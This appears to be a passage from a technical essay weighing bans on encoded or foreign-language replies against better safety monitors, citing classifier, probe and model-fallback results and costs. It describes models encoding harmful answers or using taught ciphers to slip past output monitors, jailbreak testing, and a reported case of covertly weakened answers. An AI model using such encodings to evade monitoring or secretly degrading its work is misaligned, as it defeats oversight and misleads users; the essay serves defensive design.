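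At the speeds mentioned earlier, 10 to 100 milliseconds a token, a second attempt at a reply of average length takes between 6 seconds and a minute. Replacing only the offending passage is much quicker. One retry is a sensible limit for a chatbot, because a user who has waited for two failed replies would probably rather have an explanation than wait for a third.

The new reply has to go through every check again, including the output monitor. If the model encoded a harmful answer the first time, the plain version is the first one the monitor can read properly. If the monitor catches it, the operator should record a harmful reply as well as a format breach and have someone review the conversation, because an encoding that hid harmful text is far more suspicious than a stray word of French.

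Rewriting works best when the software buffers the reply so that the user doesn't see the first version, because text that disappears from the screen is confusing. Without a buffer, the software can still enforce the 64-character limit on encoded text by counting those characters as they arrive and stopping the reply before it exceeds the limit.

Sometimes it's unclear which permitted form the user would prefer. A Papiamentu speaker may read Dutch, Spanish or both, and a programmer who asked for encoded test data may want either the plain phrases or a program that encodes them. In such cases the software should ask a short question instead of guessing. Because the user then has to send another message, the software should ask only when the answer would change the reply, and should apply that answer for the rest of the conversation.

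If no permitted form would meet the request, the model should refuse and give the reason. It could tell the novelist from the earlier example, "I can't write in your invented language here, because our safety checks can't read it. I can write the scene in English." She would then know what the problem is and what she can still get. A refusal that mentions only "a policy violation" would leave her wondering what was wrong with her dialogue.

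The operator can write these questions and refusals in advance and have a person translate them. A fixed message doesn't need monitoring, so it can appear in any language, including those the rule forbids the model to use. A Papiamentu speaker can then at least read in Papiamentu why the answer will be in Dutch.

A single breach shouldn't count against the user, since models often break the rule without being asked to. Suspending accounts over stray foreign words would mostly punish people for the model's mistakes. Repeated requests for encoded text after a clear refusal are a better reason for a person to review the account, though some of those users will be programmers who still need the encoded text as test data.

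## Choosing between a format rule and a monitor that reads more

The format rule makes up for a monitor's weakness, so it becomes less useful as the monitor improves. Monitors have improved a good deal since 2025, mainly by reading the request together with the reply and by reading the internal states of the model that writes the reply. An operator can also have a less capable model answer when the monitor's result is uncertain. Each of these methods can replace part of the rule but has its own drawbacks.

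### Two generations of monitors compared

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published results for four monitoring systems designed to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Paid testers looked for a single method that would get a model to answer eight forbidden questions. The team counted a method as a serious vulnerability if the model answered more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would.

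| System | Model guarded | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair: separate monitors for request and reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
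| Activation probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier costs 50% more than the older pair because a larger model now reads the replies. The two-stage version saves money by having a small classifier read everything and pass about 10% of the traffic to the larger one. The small classifier can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

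The last system in the table, which the team considers ready for production, replaces the small classifier with a probe and passes about 5.5% of traffic on to a second classifier. For that traffic, it combines the two raw scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, which is narrowly against raising an alarm.

These vulnerability counts are small. If the production system were no better than the older pair, chance alone would give a result this favourable about 15% of the time. Pooling the three systems that read both sides of the conversation gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that reading the request helps, but it gives little indication of which of the three systems is best.

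The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little because the classifier mostly determines how robust the system is. The testers' skill may matter more. No paid tester found a method that got full answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

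The size of the drop in refusals of harmless traffic depends on which version of the older system is the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 system added. But the version of the older pair in the table refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two systems above it in the table. Its clearest advantage is its cost, which Anthropic puts at roughly 1% of that of running the model, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

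No published result isolates the effect of banning ciphers. Sharma and colleagues combined the ban with their other safeguards, so their results reflect all of them. The fall in refusals from the 2025 prototype's 44% doesn't isolate the ban's effect either, because the team changed several other things at the same time. To measure that effect, someone would have to train the same classifier with and without the ban, then run both versions on the same attacks and harmless traffic.

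The figures in the table don't separate encoded replies from others, so an operator can't use them to show that a monitor can read Base64 or Papiamentu. But unlike a ban on encodings, an exchange classifier can sometimes detect a private meaning in ordinary words.

### Reading the model's internal states

A monitor that reads only text has to decode an encoded reply before it can judge the content, whereas the model writing the reply works from the plain text. To write "Meet at noon" in Base64, for example, the model needs the letters "Mee" to produce `TWVl`, and it also has to choose the sentence unless it is already in the conversation. The model's internal states should therefore contain some trace of the plain sentence while it writes the encoded text, and a probe can look for that trace.

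The simplest probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. Real states contain thousands of numbers, few of which have a clear meaning, but this invented example has only three. The second rises with dangerous content, and the third rises as the text looks less like ordinary writing. The weights are 0.5, 2 and −0.1, and the probe flags any text that scores above 2.

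| Reply | Internal state | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plain English | 1, 2, 0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Harmful, encoded | 1, 1.5, 3 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Harmless, encoded | 1, 0.1, 3 | 0.4 | No |
| Harmful, converted mechanically | 1, 0.5, 3 | 1.2 | No |

A format rule would treat the second and third replies alike, but the probe can distinguish them. The probe might fail on the fourth reply, because a model that converts text character by character may need to represent the letters but little of the meaning.

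*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Some companies sell fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. A customer could use it to teach a model a cipher and then ask for harmful help in that cipher. The team built a benchmark with seven models taught ciphers in this way and a larger number fine-tuned for innocent purposes, such as answering questions about proteins. They kept some ciphers and some whole cipher families out of the probes' training data.

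The probes detected more than 99% of the harmful enciphered material, including material in ciphers they hadn't encountered. They did better than OpenAI's moderation service, a separate advanced model told to look for hidden messages, and the fine-tuned model judging its own input. The same probes worked across many fine-tuned models, so they probably respond to something more stable than the look of a particular cipher.

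The result doesn't transfer directly to format rules, because these models were trained to use their ciphers. An ordinary model that follows a convention from the conversation may represent the content differently, and Youstra and colleagues left that case to future work. They also dropped two stronger ciphers because the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful replies in them. This is mildly reassuring about that model, but a more capable one might be able to.

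At least 100 separate directions in the models' internal states (sets of weights like the one in the example) each predicted harm perfectly. A probe follows only one of them, so it could miss harm that shows up along another.

The paper describes the probes' false positive rates as low to moderate, but even at 1%, a probe acting alone would block 10,000 of every million harmless replies. Cunningham and colleagues instead have their probe pass the cases it flags to a classifier, so a false alarm usually uses a little more computing time without blocking the reply.

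*NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) protects privacy by using probes to detect requests for information the person asking shouldn't have. For example, an AI agent that handles someone's records may properly give an insurance agent policy details but not information meant for the doctor. Das and Fioretto report that the probes can detect this intent even when a request is written to get past filters that judge its meaning. They also measure how far the model's internal state drifts over a conversation, which can expose a gradual attempt to get the information even if each message looks innocent.

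This supports the general idea that internal states contain information that the wording hides. But the probes check requests, not replies, and none of the three kinds of attack in the paper's threat model is specifically about encoded text. The direction that marks a privacy violation also varies with context, so a probe that works for medical records may not work for a company's payroll.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though the scoring method may underestimate the true success rate. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, the probe raised more false alarms than the classifiers on harmless scientific requests.

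The probe also takes very little computation. By the team's estimate, probing every layer of one open model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe needs access to the model's internal states, which an operator that rents its model usually doesn't have. Such an operator can choose a supplier that runs probes, but can't add one itself.

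### How useful a disguised answer is

The value of the rule also depends on how good the replies it blocks would have been. On GPQA Diamond, the science test mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The questions have four options each, so guessing alone would score about 25%. Suppose the model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then

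k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

This gives a k of 66% without an attack, 32% under the milder attack and 10% under the more damaging one. By this measure, the model kept about half of its usable knowledge under the milder attack and 15% under the more damaging one.

Both attacks also split up the request, so encoding the reply may account for only part of the loss. The loss may be smaller with newer models or other disguises. A person can ask again and compare the answers, although every attempt gives the monitor another chance to catch them.

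A format rule can increase harm because people who would have asked for an encoded reply will, if the rule works, try plain English, where the model is most accurate. Suppose the monitor misses every encoded reply, and count a full-strength harmful answer as 1. Each encoded attempt then yields 0.15 to 0.5 on average. If the monitor catches 95% of harmful plain-English replies, a plain attempt yields only 0.05, and the rule reduces the expected harm by a factor of between 3 and 10. If the monitor catches only 80%, a plain attempt yields 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 from an encoded attempt that keeps 15% of the model's knowledge. An operator whose monitor performs poorly on plain English should improve it before adopting a format rule.

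### Sending the request to a weaker model

The largest public trial of an alternative to blocking potentially dangerous replies began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice.

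These classifiers judge content, not format, but the reasoning behind them resembles the case for a fallback rule. Anthropic couldn't yet tell dangerous biology from harmless biology reliably enough, so it blocked nearly all biology and released the model for everything else. The company said the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch, but soon stopped doing so.

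Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries in the earlier table, because a session can contain many requests. If sessions had 20 requests each, and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of sessions would contain at least one false alarm.

The angriest reaction was to a much rarer measure, in which Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user, instead of switching models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The researcher Nathan Lambert called the practice "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5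 and new AI safety fables* is much more forgiving of the visible filters, which it describes as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it would make these switches visible too. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for gaps, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms.

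This argument has some merit, but it can't justify hiding a format rule. Someone who asks for Base64 and gets English notices immediately. The only way to hide the rule would be to return faulty encodings or bad translations, and a patient who relies on a mistranslated medicine label may not discover the error in time. The episode also shows that the number of affected replies is a poor measure of a safeguard's downsides. Only 0.03% of replies, or 300 in a million, were affected, but users couldn't tell which ones.

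Anthropic then made the safeguards stricter before later narrowing them. On 12 June it suspended the model after the US government imposed export controls in response to a reported way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. The post says the classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests, so that a small failure lets through only requests from that margin. A format rule works like a very wide safety margin, because it blocks everything in a given form.

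In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology-related switches in the company's own testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. After that, questions about symptoms and lab results mostly went through, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a switch, now to Claude Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), reporting on Fable 5.1 in September, gives the same 85% figure for biology, which probably refers to the August change. It also reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions for some users.

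Anthropic took two months to narrow the biology safeguard, even with a large staff and many complaints to learn from. An operator with fewer people should expect a temporary format rule to last at least that long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that flagged queries about biology and cybersecurity still go to Opus models, and that the company offers verification programmes to professionals whose work suffers.

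The visible version has some details worth copying. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a label shows which model wrote the answer, and users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching. The page also warns that files and search results can trigger a switch, which helps people who can't find anything suspicious in their own message. Programmers who connect their own software to the model get automatic switching only if they set it up.

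Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 switches higher-risk cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but blocks attempts to extract its internal reasoning. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that these switches are rarer than on Fable 5, and that a probe checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a second stage.

An operator could use the same arrangement for format. When a reply would break the rule, a weaker model could write it, with a label. Turning ten phrases into Base64 or translating a menu takes little ability, so most users would lose nothing. This makes sense if the harm requires a very capable model, as designing a new weapon does. It would not help against insults, which any model can write. It would also give speakers of less common languages worse translations, because weaker models tend to be weakest in those languages.

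### Legitimate replies lost for each harmful one stopped

In an invented example, a service writes 1,000,000 replies a month, of which 10,000 are legitimately encoded and 10 are both encoded and harmful. The monitor can't read either kind. A ban on encoded replies blocks all 10,000 legitimate ones and stops 9 of the 10 harmful ones, so it blocks about 1,100 legitimate replies for each harmful one it stops.

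A monitor that refuses 0.05% of traffic, like the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, would refuse 500 replies in the same month. The ban would block 20 times as many replies, and it covers only encoded text.

The general formula is

cost = L / [H × c × (1 − m) × (1 − s)]

- L is the number of legitimate replies lost.
- H is the number of harmful encoded replies.
- c is the share of those that the rule stops.
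- m is the share that the monitor would have stopped anyway, assuming that the monitor and the rule make independent mistakes.
- s is the share of the remaining people who then get an equally harmful answer another way.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Legitimate replies lost | Harmful replies prevented | Cost per harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10,000 | 9 | 1,100 |
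| Legitimate encoded replies are a tenth as common | 1,000 | 9 | 110 |
| Exceptions and rewriting save 80% of legitimate replies | 2,000 | 9 | 220 |
| A harmless weaker model answers, well enough for 90% of legitimate users | 1,000 | 9 | 110 |
| Harmful replies are a tenth as common | 10,000 | 0.9 | 11,000 |
| The monitor already catches half of encoded harm | 10,000 | 4.5 | 2,200 |
| The monitor already catches 90% | 10,000 | 0.9 | 11,000 |
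| Two-thirds of the people find another way | 10,000 | 3 | 3,300 |

The estimates vary more when several assumptions change at once. If few legitimate replies are encoded and the exceptions work well, the format rule affects about 22 legitimate replies for each harmful one. That number rises to about 110,000 on a coding tool where a tenth of all replies legitimately contain encoded text, there are no exceptions, and the monitor already catches 90% of harmful replies.

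An operator can measure most of these numbers. It can count legitimate encoded replies in a sample of its traffic and run a coverage test to see what the monitor catches. A program that decodes standard formats for the monitor may be enough to move an operator from the first row to a row where the monitor already catches much of the harm.

The number of harmful replies is much harder to estimate, because the monitor missed them. Ten per million would be 26,000 a day on a service the size of ChatGPT in mid-2025, which seems far too many for serious attempts to build weapons. One per 100 million would be 26 a day. There may also be fewer legitimate replies than in the example. If one programming message in a thousand on ChatGPT needs an encoded reply, that makes about 42 per million messages of all kinds. With 42 legitimate replies per million messages and one harmful reply per 100 million,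 a rule that stops 90% of the harmful replies would block about 4,700 legitimate ones for each harmful one it stops.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. The rule is worth having if the expected damage from one harmful reply exceeds the total loss from the legitimate replies blocked to stop it. Suppose each blocked reply wastes five minutes of the user's time, worth $2. Stopping one harmful reply in the original example then costs about $2,200, which is far too much to prevent bad language. But if one harmful reply in a million led to an attack that did $10 billion of damage, the expected damage per harmful reply would be $10,000, and the rule would be worth having.

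These invented prices make it possible to see what would change the decision:

| Version of the rule | Cost per harmful reply prevented | Worth it at $10,000? | At $4,900, if disguise halves the answer's value? | At $1,500, if disguise leaves 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ban, monitor reads no encoded text | $2,200 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exceptions save 80% | $440 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain ban, monitor already catches 90% | $22,000 | No | No | No |
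| Exceptions save 80%, monitor already catches 90% | $4,400 | Yes | Barely | No |

A plain ban makes sense with a poor monitor but becomes a mistake once the monitor catches 90% of encoded harm. Adding exceptions keeps the rule worthwhile for longer, and an operator can write them in a few days, well before a better monitor is ready. However, the $10,000 is a guess, and an operator that thinks an attack is ten times more likely would keep even the plain ban.

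The ban on other languages needs a separate calculation. Translators' and interpreters' tasks alone made up 0.71% of Claude usage in January 2026, or 7,100 per million if usage corresponds roughly to replies. A strict rule that stops 9 harmful replies per million would therefore block about 800 translations for each one. That looks less harmful than the ban on encodings, but the five-minute estimate of lost time is too low for someone who can't read the language they need and has no one to ask. If the rule allows every language the monitor covers, most of those translations go through, and the monitor can read the harmful ones among them.
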